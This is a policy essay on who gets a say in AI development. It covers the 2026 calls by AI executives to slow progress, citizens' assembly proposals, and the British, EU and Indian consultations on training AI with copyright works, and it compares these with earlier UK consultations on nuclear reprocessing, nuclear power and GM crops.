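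On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to improve AI capabilities more slowly. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) summarises the argument. Amodei had seen little sense in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak to do much harm or to teach researchers much about the dangers. By 2026 AI was helping to build its successors, and he thought an extra year or two before it reached "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent the time on safety. Under his three-stage plan, independent evaluators would get employee-like access to each company, companies would agree on common standards, and governments would negotiate international limits, possibly including a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself.

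Altman agreed within hours and promised evaluators the same access. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had already proposed an industry-wide body to test models before release, also gave his support. But President Donald Trump said "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*.

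None of the executives proposed to stop building. Amodei presented his plan as a middle way between building too fast, which he called reckless, and not building, which he said would deprive people of the benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers. But the Jakarta Post reports that more than 70 British MPs and peers urged Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a law against developing superintelligence and to seek an international agreement to prevent it. World leaders discussed the AI race at the United Nations later in September, and FLI's Anthony Aguirre welcomed their calls for pacing but wanted practical solutions (Aguirre 2026, *Statement*).

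The dispute involved executives, their present and former staff, researchers and politicians. Voters had elected some of the politicians, and a parliament is a proper place to debate a ban. But nobody in the dispute appears to have asked the public how fast AI should be developed. As Sharma describes it, Amodei's three-stage plan gives the work to evaluators, companies and governments.

Unlike US Steel in Gary, leaders of the AI industry put the issue on the agenda themselves and so had a large part in defining it, mostly as a matter of letting safety research catch up. Many people want slower progress for other reasons, and the Economist/YouGov poll found widespread worry about jobs and the economy. A pace slow enough for safety testing may still be too fast for someone who has to retrain. Andrew Lensen, an AI lecturer in Wellington, thought people should be a bit sceptical, since technology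 companies may be pushing stories of danger as marketing or to keep out competitors (expert comments in Tribe 2026, *Should we put the brakes on AI?*).

### An assembly to set the pace

The idea of putting such questions to randomly chosen citizens is older than this dispute. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) made an early case for it in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, hoped that a global assembly then being set up to discuss climate change could later discuss AI. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI was still designing community assemblies in September 2026.

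In August, Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore set out a faster plan in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. AI companies would use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people within months. Participants would then hold discussions online, followed by national assemblies leading to a global one. She suggested opening with the question "What do you want this technology to do for you, if anything?" and also asking what AI should never be allowed to do and who should govern it.

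These questions are much broader than the companies' own, and the words "if anything" leave room for a refusal, but none mentions pace. The first stage would also miss people who avoid chatbots, who may well be the most sceptical. As proof that companies can reach huge numbers of people, Landemore cites Anthropic's use of an AI interviewer in 2025 to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in a week. But they were all customers describing how they used AI and hoped to use it, so this was closer to user research than to a public consultation. Landemore concedes that such samples may be unrepresentative and that the models summarising the answers are not neutral, and relies on the later stages to correct these problems.

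A month later she turned to pace, in an essay with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) argue that there are two races, one between companies and another between the United States and China. American companies and officials use the race with China as their main excuse for not accepting binding rules in the race between companies. Landemore and Tang compare both races to the stag hunt from game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them could leave and catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, and a hunter goes after the hare only if he doubts that the others will stay. The stag stands for development slow enough to make safe, and the hare for a temporary lead.

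A small example with invented numbers shows why trust matters so much here. Suppose two companies each get 4 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A company that thinks its rival will slow down with probability p can expect these payoffs:

Slow down: 4p

Race: 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2

Slowing down is better for each company when 4p > p + 2, where p is the probability that the other company also slows down. This holds when p is above 2/3, so a company that is confident enough in the other doesn't need a world government to force it to slow down.

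This result depends on racing alone being worth 3. If it is worth 5, the company that races can expect 5p + 2(1 − p) = 3p + 2, which is more than 4p whatever the rival does. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, which reassurance alone cannot solve. Landemore and Tang think the stag hunt is the right model because a lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. Their argument rests on this point, which depends on what governments believe. A president who thinks the danger is exaggerated may value the lead more than a shared slowdown, which would give him a reason to race even if he fully trusted China to slow down.

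If Landemore and Tang are right about the payoffs, the companies and governments need assurance, which the essay says requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit are a first step toward verification. But the companies engage them and define the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival has little reason to trust their verdict, and a rival government has even less. Landemore and Tang want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the companies and national governments.

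Such an assembly might well be more believable than a company's own evaluators, but its members could not inspect a training run. They would depend on experts with access to the leading companies in both countries, but only American companies made the September promises. Without that access, the assembly could recommend a pace, but each company could still suspect the others of ignoring it.

Direct replies to the essay are hard to find, though some earlier writing bears on it. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that assemblies are exceptionally well suited to judging what a society values and how much risk it will accept for it. They work slowly, which helps with that task but would be a handicap in a technical emergency. This suggests that an assembly should decide beforehand how much risk is acceptable, and evaluators should judge whether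 a particular model exceeds it. Xiyue's example is France's climate convention, which turned an emissions target into concrete policies. An assembly on the pace of AI development would have to choose the target itself, which is harder.

Lensen would "love to see" a global agreement to slow AI but finds it hard to imagine in the current political climate. He notes that the treaty that protected the ozone layer succeeded because the harmful chemicals had a clear alternative and acting cost much less. An assembly does not remove this obstacle, since governments would still have to act on its advice. Somebody would also have to fund it and write its question. In August Landemore asked the companies to run the first stage of her consultation, but the September plan requires independence from them, and it is not obvious who else has both the money and the reach.

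### The test applied to building and to pace

Whether to build advanced AI is several questions, which different bodies could decide. No company can decide whether anyone builds superintelligence, so leaving that question out of a company's consultation fails the fourth part of the test. A company can, however, decide whether to build its own next, more powerful model. Some people object to that, since 30% of Americans wanted nobody ever to develop superhuman AI, and developers have an obvious stake in going ahead. The remits of the company exercises excluded this objection by starting from a product that already existed or that the company assumed would succeed.

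Meta's forum on AI glasses took place a month after FLI's poll, when Meta had already said it intended to build superhuman AI. A forum on glasses need not cover whether to build it if people can raise that question elsewhere, but they can't in any of Meta's known forums. Together, these forums probably amount to a non-decision on building superhuman AI. The case for this is weaker than the case for a non-decision on pace, because so many voters stop supporting a ban when standards are an option.

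There is less evidence of non-decisions by governments. Britain could ban the development of superintelligence on its own territory, as the 70 parliamentarians want. But the second part of the test requires an act, rule or format that blocked the demand, and the lack of a consultation is hardly enough. The Swiss assembly doesn't show that its organisers blocked the question either, because members were free to raise whether to build advanced AI and how fast, and chose other priorities.

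The demand to slow AI development is broader and older. In an AI Policy Institute poll from August 2023, included in Public Citizen's list, 72% of voters preferred to slow it down. Anthropic's 2023 exercise left out the question of pace, but there had seemed to be too little evidence from that year to call this a non-decision. The poll makes a non-decision probable there too, although it cannot show that any of Anthropic's participants tried to raise the issue.

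New evidence also suggests that companies could have acted on an answer. Sharma reports that OpenAI temporarily slowed its scaling after the Hugging Face break-in, and delayed parts of the development and release of its Astra model while it strengthened safeguards. OpenAI evidently had some control over its own pace, though whether one company could keep this up while its rivals raced ahead is a separate question. Now that Amodei and Altman have publicly called pace a choice, neither of their companies could plausibly claim to have left it out of a future consultation by mistake.

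## Have people been asked whether their data may be used?

The use of people's work to train AI has had its own large public consultation, unlike the pace of AI development. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the British government asked whether developers should need permission to train models on copyright works. It received more than 11,500 replies, and most respondents rejected ministers' preferred option. Companies have hardly raised the question in their own consultations, partly because they usually consult people after they have trained the model.

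### Data first, consultation afterwards

A developer first collects text, images and other material, often billions of items, much of it copied from the web by automated programs called crawlers. In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts missing pieces of this material, such as the next word, and software adjusts the model's internal numbers, or weights, after each attempt. A constitution or the Model Spec usually influences the model during fine-tuning, which comes later and uses smaller sets of data. The developer therefore settles whose writing a chatbot learns from long before the public is asked how the chatbot should behave.

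In Collective Constitutional AI, the model with the public's constitution and the standard model had the same training data, so nothing the participants wrote could affect whose work was used to train either model.

A refusal that comes after training is hard to act on. As the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, a model does not store works as a database does. Each work shifts the model's weights slightly, so there is usually no file to delete, although a model can memorise a work that appears many times in its training data. The sure way to remove a work's influence is to retrain the model without it. In its reply to the British consultation, OpenAI warned of "a cycle of verification, removal, and retraining" if people could reserve their rights at any time.

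A company could reasonably say that a consultation on a finished model is the wrong place to ask for permission to use people's data. But the company is normally preparing its next model by then, and it could ask about the data for that one.

### What consent could mean

The main arrangements for using people's data differ in who has to act first and what happens to the work of someone who never hears about them.

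| Arrangement | What the developer must do | If the creator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Prior permission | Get a licence before copying the work | The developer may not use it |
| Opting out | Check whether the owner has reserved the rights | The developer may use it |
| Payment without permission | Pay a fee under rules set by law | The developer may use it, and the creator should get a share |
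| Collective licensing | Make a deal with a body that represents many creators | It depends on whether the creator has authorised that body |

People can refuse under the first two arrangements, but under the third they can only collect payment. India's industry department proposed a version of the third in December 2025. Developers could train on any work they had lawful access to, and a government agency would collect the fees and pass them on through the bodies that represent creators.

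How well an opt-out substitutes for prior permission depends largely on how easy it is to object. The most common tool is robots.txt, a file that website owners use to tell crawlers what to leave alone. It works for whole sites, so a photographer can't use it to protect a picture on a client's site. The UK government conceded in its consultation paper that the tool cannot register reservations attached to individual works, and that owners cannot use it to allow search engines but refuse generative AI.

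The UK government later described two possible outcomes of an opt-out. If most owners used it, developers would still need licences for nearly everything, much as they do now. If few did, because it was too difficult, developers could use most online material without paying. Small creators would probably lose the most in the second case, since they have the least time and legal help. Several developers also opposed the opt-out, because they feared the first case.

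### Four options, one of them preferred

Britain's previous government had already consulted in 2021 and then decided to let anyone mine copyright works for commercial purposes, with no opt-out, according to *UK Government consultation on copyright and AI* (2024), an article by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. That government dropped the plan after intense lobbying by the creative industries, according to *UK government launches consultation on AI and copyright*, by the law firm Reed Smith.

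The UK government's consultation paper *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) offered four options for "data mining", the automated analysis of large amounts of material, which includes AI training. The government preferred option 3. It has published two sets of results, in its *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) and its March 2026 report.

| Option | Online replies only (December 2025) | Online and email replies (March 2026) |
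|---|---|---|
| 0. Leave the law as it is | 7% | 10% |
| 1. Require a licence in all cases | 88% | 81% |
| 2. Allow data mining with few or no restrictions | 0.5% | Very few |
| 3. Allow it unless the owner opts out, with transparency rules (preferred) | 3% | 3% |

The final count was 11,520 replies, 10,110 through an online form and 1,410 by email. The two columns differ because officials later recorded the preferences of people who had replied by email. If both sets of percentages are shares of all the replies counted, emails in favour of leaving the law alone were about as common as emails in favour of option 1. The two groups held similar views anyway, since many supporters of option 1 thought the existing law already required a licence and mainly wanted developers to disclose what they had used so that owners could enforce the law.

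More than 3,000 replies followed templates that campaigners had circulated. Even if all of these came through the online form and backed option 1, more than 80% of the remaining online replies would still have supported it. But respondents chose to reply, and most spoke for creators and rights holders. The figures therefore show overwhelming opposition among creators who replied, but are not an estimate of British public opinion.

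The government handled the replies more carefully than Canada did a year later. It promised that people would read every reply without using AI, and about 80 officials and analysts did so. Its summary also shows how many people rejected the government's idea, which Canada's summary does not.

### Why this was a partial exclusion

The government asked about permission in a way that favoured one answer. In the foreword, ministers wrote that "This status quo cannot continue", which ruled out option 0 before anyone had replied. The paper's three objectives were control for rights holders, access for developers and transparency. "Access" meant that developers should be able to use large volumes of online content "easily, lawfully and without infringing copyright". A rule that developers must ask first was bound to do badly against that objective, and the paper warned that this rule, option 1,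 could significantly damage the British AI sector.

Question 1 asked whether people agreed that option 3 was most likely to meet these objectives. Only question 2 asked which option they preferred. The next six were about an exception like the one in option 3, including how owners should reserve their rights and what should happen if a developer ignored them. For a novelist who wanted developers to ask permission first, most of the opening questions were therefore about the design of a system she opposed.

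This approach has some merit, because a government with a plan ought to disclose it, and critics can challenge a plan more easily than a vague list of possibilities. The paper argued against each of the other options, as British courts sometimes require. It also said that ministers had not decided the law's precise form, and question 4 invited other proposals.

The consultation still omitted some issues and options. The government's March report acknowledges that it contained no specific questions about enforcing current law against developers who mine works without a licence. Many people demanded such enforcement anyway. The consultation also had no separate option for Indian-style compulsory payment or for the research-only exceptions that several respondents proposed. Some respondents were strongly hostile to AI development in general, but they could not express this view through the four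 copyright options.

Under the four-part test, the question of permission was not a non-decision. Officials put it on the agenda, then counted and reported the answers. The objectives and the order of the questions were biased, but too weakly to produce the answer the government wanted, probably because the people affected were unusually well organised. They had unions, trade bodies and lawyers, and they had already defeated one exception.

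Parliament also helped by taking up the issue while debating a data bill. The resulting Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required ministers to report on all four options and assess what each would cost.

### What the government did with the answer

On 18 March 2026 the government announced that it no longer preferred a broad exception with an opt-out, but it did not adopt option 1 instead. It said it would not change copyright law until it was confident that reform would work. In the meantime it proposed to gather more evidence, follow court cases abroad and develop "best practice" on disclosure with industry. The status quo therefore remains in place, although the government had said it could not continue and only about a tenth of respondents supported it as an option in its own right.

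In Bachrach and Baratz's terms, this looks like a decision to do nothing rather than a non-decision, because ministers considered the demand in public and gave reasons for waiting. The delay also does not plainly favour developers, since anyone who copies works in Britain still needs a licence unless one of a few narrow exceptions applies.

The large developers mostly train their models outside Britain, usually in the United States. The consultation paper had described option 1 as a rule that firms could not avoid by training abroad. In March the government decided not to change the law on models developed overseas for now, partly because companies might withdraw them from Britain. A court had meanwhile ruled, in a case between the picture agency Getty Images and the developer Stability AI, that importing a model could infringe copyright in principle, but only if the model contained copies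 of the works. It found no evidence that Stability's model did. The case is under appeal, and the law firm Lewis Silkin expects no ruling until 2027 (*The Manchester Creative Industries AI Summit*, 2026). British writers may therefore have a right to refuse that does not cover the models most people use.

The matter was still unsettled after the prime minister changed in July. Edward Phelan's petition to Parliament, *Protect creators' rights*, called for developers to be legally required to name the copyright works they train on. It passed 10,000 signatures, and on 27 August the government replied that it was still considering what role greater transparency could play. In a letter dated 13 October, *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), the committee chair Caroline Dinenage asked which minister was now responsible.

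Later that month, Andy Burnham's government took part in a summit in Manchester on AI and the creative industries. The summit's draft principles took permission as their starting point, and the law firm Lewis Silkin thought a return to the opt-out was unlikely. But ministers had not formally ruled out an exception for commercial data mining by early December, according to News Anyway's *Cambridge report finds UK creatives want AI firms forced to disclose training* (2026).

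### Who counted as a rights holder

Anyone with an interest could reply to the consultation, and the law defines creators broadly. Copyright covers informal works such as letters and family photographs as well as novels and films. Someone who has answered gardening questions on the discussion site Reddit for ten years probably owns the copyright in many of those answers.

This ownership gives users little control, because they grant the site a licence when they sign up. Reddit has agreements that let Google and OpenAI train on its users' posts. If Britain adopted option 1, such an agreement would presumably satisfy it. The developer would have a licence and Reddit would be paid, without anyone having asked the gardener. So even the strictest option in the consultation offered ordinary users no new way to refuse.

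The UK government's paper noted that the standard terms of some services give users little choice, and that the person who controls the rights to a work often did not make it. It asked whether current licensing met the needs of "creators and performers", and later invited people to name anyone else with "specific licensing needs". It also promised that officials would talk to children, parents and teachers about the use of school pupils' work. It did not ask whether people who post online should be able to keep their posts out of training.

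Professional authors can be in a similar position. Clementine Collett of the University of Cambridge interviewed 19 representatives of creative industry bodies and held a workshop with 35 creators, policy experts and officials. News Anyway reports that some participants described publishers selling AI rights without letting authors opt out, and authors then finding vague or anonymous entries on their royalty statements. HarperCollins, by contrast, is said to ask each author's permission and split the fee equally. An author's say therefore depends on the publisher as well as the law, and would still do so under "licensing in all cases".

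People who appear in the data but did not write it have no standing under copyright law. If a newspaper reports on a patient's illness, the newspaper owns the article, but nobody owns the facts. The patient must rely on data protection law, under which consent is only one of several grounds for using personal information. In *Our response to UK Government's consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence*, Britain's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), told ministers that some copyright material is also personal data and asked them to consider how the two sets of rules overlap.

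The ICO had held its own consultation in 2024. Osborne Clarke's legal guide *Artificial intelligence* lists the five topics covered, including the legal basis for scraping the web to train generative models and how to build individual rights into those models. The consultation came closer to the position of ordinary users. But the ICO asked which legal ground could justify the scraping, which is a question for lawyers, and it largely kept to its original views afterwards.

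The evidence does not establish that the ordinary user's question was a non-decision. The framing left the question out, the government could have included it, and the government had a stake because it wanted developers to have easy access to data. But the evidence is weak on the first part of the test. The replies that officials describe come overwhelmingly from creators, businesses and researchers, and there is little sign of people demanding a say over their forum posts. People may not mind, or each person's posts may be worth so little that hardly anyone would organise over them, which was Olson's point about collective action.

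### Consent for things nobody owns alone

Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth of CIP argued in *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (2023) that individual rights are the wrong place to start. Models depend heavily on the digital commons, shared resources such as Wikipedia, public forums and open-source software that many people have built together. Developers take value from these resources and have no process for returning it. They may also damage the commons, for example by filling the web with generated text or giving people less reason to contribute.

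Copyright and privacy law both cover the use of an individual's work or information, but one editor's share of Wikipedia is tiny, and most of the text is under a licence that already allows reuse. Any harm falls on Wikipedia itself and on everyone who relies on it. Huang and Siddarth therefore proposed collective remedies. Developers would disclose their data, help pay for independent monitoring and contribute good data to the commons, and communities that supplied data for fine-tuning could own a share of the result.

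The argument explains why giving every user an "I agree" box would not settle the matter, but it is less helpful on who should decide. Most of these remedies concern what developers owe in return, so a community could receive all of them without ever having had the chance to refuse. It is also unclear who could refuse on a community's behalf. Wikimedia, which hosts Wikipedia, told the British government that developers may use its material for machine learning but that attribution is a core principle of its licences. Wikipedia's thousands of volunteer editors may want stricter or looser terms.

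A few months after Huang and Siddarth made this argument, their organisation ran the chatbot exercise with Anthropic. The exercise took the training data as given, although the organisers were plainly aware of the issue.

The Ubuntu-AI project, which OpenAI funded through its Democratic Inputs grants, made African artists' consent and payment conditions for using their work in training. Artists could therefore decide before a developer trained a model on their work. The approach suits the small, specialised collections that developers use for fine-tuning, because the contributors can be identified and the material is hard to get elsewhere. It would be far harder to apply to the billions of items used in pre-training. A model fine-tuned with artists' consent may also be built on a larger model trained on the work of people who were not asked.

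### Who has asked since, and who has not

India and the European Union have since consulted on training data, and both have approached it through copyright. India's consultation, which closed in February 2026, concerned a compulsory licensing scheme in which creators would be paid but could not refuse the use of their work.

The European Commission published a call for evidence in May 2026 and a second consultation that ran until 3 November. EU law already has an opt-out much like the one Britain considered, but the Commission acknowledges that rights holders who use it have trouble enforcing their choice. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026), the Commission said its list of possible measures was not exhaustive and did not indicate its preferences. This avoids the main fault of the British paper. But the Commission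 called the exercise "targeted" and asked about the barriers facing rights holders and AI providers.

None of these exercises put the question to a cross-section of the public with time to learn about it. Meta's forums took that approach to chatbots, and the Swiss assembly took it to AI in general. An ordinary user could join such a group without having to qualify as a creator.

The AI companies have less excuse than they had in 2023. OpenAI responded to the British consultation, so by February 2025 it knew that many people objected to training without permission. Yet when it published its study of the Model Spec later that year, none of the twelve principles in the prompts was about where training data comes from. OpenAI has a financial stake in the question because licences cost money, and its deal with Reddit shows that it can choose to pay for data. It could fairly answer that British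 creators had another forum, one with the power to change the law. That answer does not cover the gardener on Reddit, because neither OpenAI nor the government asked the gardener's question.

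## How have consultations on other technologies handled the basic question?

British governments have several times asked in public whether the country should have a controversial technology at all. They did so for nuclear reprocessing in 1977, genetically modified (GM) crops in 2003 and new nuclear power stations in 2006. Most AI consultations leave this question out, so these cases are a chance to check whether asking it changed the decision.

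### Windscale: a broad question and a narrow procedure

In the mid-1970s the state-owned company British Nuclear Fuels wanted to build a plant called THORP at Windscale in Cumbria. The plant would separate uranium and plutonium from the used fuel of British and foreign power stations so that they could be used as fuel again. The company applied separately for the less contentious parts of its plans, such as access to the site, and the county council approved them on 1 March 1977. Later that month the environment secretary, Peter Shore, took over the decision on THORP from the council and ordered a public inquiry, according to Greenhalgh, a former director of the British Nuclear Forum, an industry body. A judge, Roger Parker, heard evidence from 14 June to 4 November, advised by two specialists.

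Parker began the Windscale inquiry with the basic question of whether Britain should reprocess spent oxide fuel from nuclear reactors at all. He then asked whether Windscale was the right place, and whether the plant should be big enough to take foreign fuel as well. Objectors raised concerns about the spread of nuclear weapons, terrorism and civil liberties. Parker still recommended the plant, and Parliament approved it in 1978.

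The sociologist Brian Wynne both studied the inquiry and took part in it as an activist. In his book about it, *Rationality and Ritual*, he criticises the judicial procedure and the assumptions behind it. His argument, as he explained it to Antonsen and Nilsen (2013) in *Strife of Brian*, was that a scientific and legal style of reasoning became a ritual that lent public authority to a political commitment, partly by making the public's concerns passive.

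A lawyer can cross-examine a witness on how much radiation someone who eats local fish would get from the plant's discharges. It is much harder to cross-examine anyone on whether Britain should commit itself to using plutonium, or whether the nuclear industry deserves to be trusted. An objector could break such a worry into factual claims, but the judge could then reject each claim without ever considering the worry as a whole.

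In Bachrach and Baratz's terms, this is mobilisation of bias, because the remit allowed the basic question but the procedure favoured one kind of answer to it. Wynne was not a neutral observer, and an inquiry needs some way to tell good evidence from bad. Taking an argument apart is a sensible way to test it, but it works less well when people disagree about what the decision is for. Wynne regards that as a political matter that experts can inform but should not settle.

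The open agenda at the Windscale inquiry produced a long public record and some delay, but did not change the decision. THORP, the reprocessing plant at issue, opened in 1994. In the same year Britain shut its last fast reactor, the type meant to run on the plutonium from THORP, so the objectors had been right to ask whether the country would need the plutonium.

### A promise to consult on nuclear power

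In 2003 the British government's policy was not to support new nuclear power stations. According to *Power hungry*, by the lawyers Thornton and Edwards, the government promised "the fullest public consultation" before any change. It announced a review in November 2005, consulted, and backed new stations in July 2006. Greenpeace went to court, arguing that the government had broken its promise.

The High Court agreed on 15 February 2007, when Mr Justice Sullivan found that "something has gone clearly and radically wrong". According to Modern Power Systems' *High court set back to UK nuclear plans*, the consultation did not present proposals and information on the main issues, and much of what people needed to know about costs and radioactive waste came out only after it had closed. The environmental news site edie quotes the judge as calling the information it did give on waste "not merely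 inadequate but also misleading". The Climate Litigation Database's *Greenpeace v. Secretary of State for Trade and Industry* adds that the court thought people had too little time to reply.

The government had therefore asked whether to build nuclear power stations, but then made the question nearly impossible to answer well. Someone who doesn't know what a power station will cost, or where its waste will go, can say little more than that they like or dislike nuclear power, and a minister can easily set such replies aside.

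Greenpeace had asked the court to quash the decision, but the court only declared the process unlawful, which left the government free to correct it. The trade and industry secretary, Alistair Darling, accepted the ruling and promised to consult properly, but told the BBC that the decision could not wait beyond the end of 2007. His department said the judgment was about the process, not the principle of nuclear power.

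In January 2008, after a second consultation, the government again backed new nuclear stations. The ruling had delayed it by about eighteen months and forced it to publish a fuller case, but the policy stayed the same. A court can do little more, because judges can decide whether ministers consulted properly but not whether Britain should have nuclear power. The ruling also relied heavily on a promise the government had chosen to make, so a cautious minister might respond by promising less.

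### GM Nation?

The 2003 debate on GM crops went furthest in letting the public shape the questions. An official advisory commission had called for an open process on whether farmers should commercially grow the GM crops then in field trials. The government agreed to pay for a debate and put it under an independent board with members from all sides of the dispute.

*Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005) is an account of GM Nation?, the UK's public debate on genetically modified crops, by its official evaluators, who were unpaid because the debate's budget did not cover evaluation. In November 2002 the organisers held nine workshops of 16 to 20 people, eight of them for members of the public who had not been active on the issue. They used what participants said to prepare the questions and background material for the main debate.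 Anthropic used the pilots for its 2023 consultation for roughly the opposite purpose, to keep later participants within the scope it had set.

The feedback form had thirteen statements to agree or disagree with and two open questions. One of the open questions asked under what circumstances people would find it acceptable to grow GM crops in the United Kingdom. An opponent could answer "none", whereas Canada's question about the barriers to adopting AI gave opponents no similar way to reject the technology.

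The main debate lasted six weeks in June and July 2003. About 20,000 people attended more than 600 meetings, and over 36,500 sent in the form. The campaign site GMWatch reproduced the official analysis in *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003). In a random sample of 2,045 forms, 54% of respondents said they never wanted GM crops grown in the country. Another 18% would accept them only if there was no risk of cross-contamination, 13% wanted more research first, and 2% would accept them in any circumstances. Altogether 49% named some condition, so a few people must have both said "never" and named a condition.

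These people were not typical. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports interviews with a representative sample of 1,363 people just after the debate, in which 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither. Opposition had been 56% in a similar poll that February, so the debate does not seem to have turned the country against GM. The share who would like the government to consult them personally on GM food rose from 27% in 2002 to 45%, though the earlier figure comes from only 296 people.

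The organisers had expected enthusiasts to dominate the open meetings, so they also recruited 77 people from a cross-section of the public. These people met in ten groups, spent two weeks looking into the subject and keeping diaries, and then met again. According to the Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*, the groups did not want early commercial growing either, but they preferred delaying it to banning it. By the second meeting they were more convinced of the medical benefits and more worried about the risks. Critics objected that such a small group could not show what the whole population thought. Taken with the survey, though, the groups' views suggest that the open meetings exaggerated outright rejection but correctly showed that few people were keen to start commercial growing.

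Rowe and colleagues found that participants enjoyed the events and generally thought them fair, but that the debate had too little time and money, did not attract a representative public, and started before its board had decided what would count as success. Its chairman, Malcolm Grant, said in Open University's *GM* that "we ran the debate on empty the whole time", although he had got the budget doubled. Michael Meacher, environment minister until 2003, thought the government had been stingy because it did not want too many people involved. A Commons committee blamed an "absurdly tight deadline", according to GMWatch's *Government face GM debate criticism*. The science review, the economic study and the results of the field trials all appeared late in the debate or after it, so people had to answer before they had the evidence, much as they would over nuclear power three years later.

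### What happened to the crops

On 9 March 2004, the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, announced that Britain would oppose growing GM beet and oilseed rape under the management used in the trials. It would agree in principle to one variety of GM maize, on conditions, and would not impose a general ban on GM crops (Hansard, 2004).

The Conservative MP John Whittingdale asked what the point of the debate had been if the government ignored the 90% of the public who opposed GM crops. Beckett answered that it had never been meant as a referendum. She was right about the terms, and Whittingdale had mistaken the participants for the public, but she did not say what difference the participants' views had made. Whittingdale also quoted leaked minutes in which a cabinet committee said the public was "unlikely to be receptive" to the decision, so ministers went ahead knowing what people thought.

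The dispute over the maize was about what to compare it with, the sort of choice that Wynne thinks experts should not make alone. In the trials, GM maize did less harm to farmland wildlife than conventional maize. But farmers had treated much of the conventional maize with atrazine, a powerful weedkiller that the European Union was phasing out, and Whittingdale called the comparison invalid. Beckett replied that independent scientists had looked at this and still found the results sound. Wynne makes a similar complaint about the EU's food safety authority, which compares GM crops with intensive farming. A crop may look no worse than usual by that standard but needlessly damaging when compared with ecological farming. The choice of comparison therefore partly determines the answer, and the GM debate kept the science separate from the public discussion.

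Three weeks after Beckett's statement, plans to grow the maize ended too. Bayer, the only company with permission to grow it, withdrew because the conditions, which were still unspecified, would make an old variety unprofitable. Times Higher Education's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* (2004) reports that the government then expected no GM crops in Britain for the "foreseeable future".

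The participants who wanted no GM crops got their way for the time being, but it is much less clear that the debate was the reason. The trials had ruled out the beet and the oilseed rape, and one of the conditions on the maize dealt with atrazine. Beckett said that people wanted strict rules and labelling and that her policy provided them. Rowe and colleagues, however, found that the government had based its policy on other concerns, with no clear input from the debate. The debate may have made it harder to approve the maize without conditions, which would have mattered a good deal, but nobody has shown this.

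### What the law requires, and of whom

Greenpeace could sue because English law sets standards for public consultations. Legal Action Group's *R (Moseley) v Haringey LBC [2014] UKSC 56* quotes at length from the leading judgment, which takes four requirements from a 1985 case about school closures. A public authority must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, give enough reasons for people to reply intelligently, allow enough time for replies, and conscientiously take them into account. It may say which option it prefers, as long as the other options are clear.

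Haringey, a London borough, planned to cut the help that poorer residents got with their council tax by about a fifth. It could instead have raised the tax, spent less on services or used its reserves, but it presented the cut as the inevitable result of reduced funding from central government. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled the consultation unlawful. Lord Reed wrote that because Haringey had disguised its own choice, "there was no consultation on the fundamental basis of the scheme". The cut remained in place, however. According to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2014), the court declined to order a new consultation because that would have been disproportionate.

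The judges agreed on the result but not quite on the reason. *Fairness, Consultation, and the Supreme Court* (Clayton, 2015) compares the two main opinions. Lord Wilson relied on a general duty to be fair, which sometimes requires an authority to consult people on options it has already discarded. Lord Reed relied more on the particular statute, whose purpose he took to be public participation. He thought ordinary residents could not take part meaningfully unless they had some idea of how else the council might cover the shortfall. On his approach, an authority consulting under a different statute might have to say less.

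Neither judge wanted an authority to list every possibility. *There Is No Alternative*, from 4-5 Gray's Inn Square, notes that an earlier court had warned that this would make consultations inordinately complex. The barristers' chambers 11KBW (2015) describes a later case in which a Welsh council consulted on cutting money for nursery education. The court held that the council did not have to discuss other ways to balance its budget. The alternative that mattered was keeping the funding, and the council had put that to the public.

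Suppose an English council had a legal duty to consult on replacing its benefits staff with an AI system, and told residents that its budget left no other choice. If that was untrue, *Moseley* would give the residents a good case. The Welsh ruling suggests that the council would have to present keeping the staff as the alternative. But Lord Reed said that there is no general duty at common law to consult everyone whom a measure may affect. A duty arises from a statute, a promise, an established practice or a sufficiently strong interest, and an authority with no such duty need not consult.

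These rules bind public authorities in England and Wales. British ministers had to follow them when they consulted on copyright and AI, and they did set out options they opposed. The rules do not apply to the Canadian government or to private companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta when they ask people about their chatbots.

The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on public participation in environmental decisions, requires participation to begin early, "when all options are open and effective public participation can take place". Under the treaty's official guidance, those options include not going ahead at all, the "zero option". In the Greenpeace case, the High Court reminded the government that it had ratified the Convention and was bound by it.

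The Convention binds its parties, which include the European Union but not the United States or Canada. It covers environmental matters, and its firmest duties apply to listed projects such as nuclear plants and large power stations. It could become relevant to AI if a company wanted to build a large gas-fired power station for a data centre in Britain. The permitting authority would then have to let people object to the power station while it could still refuse the permit. The treaty would give them no say over the models the company trained at the data centre, and it does not require the company to consult anyone.

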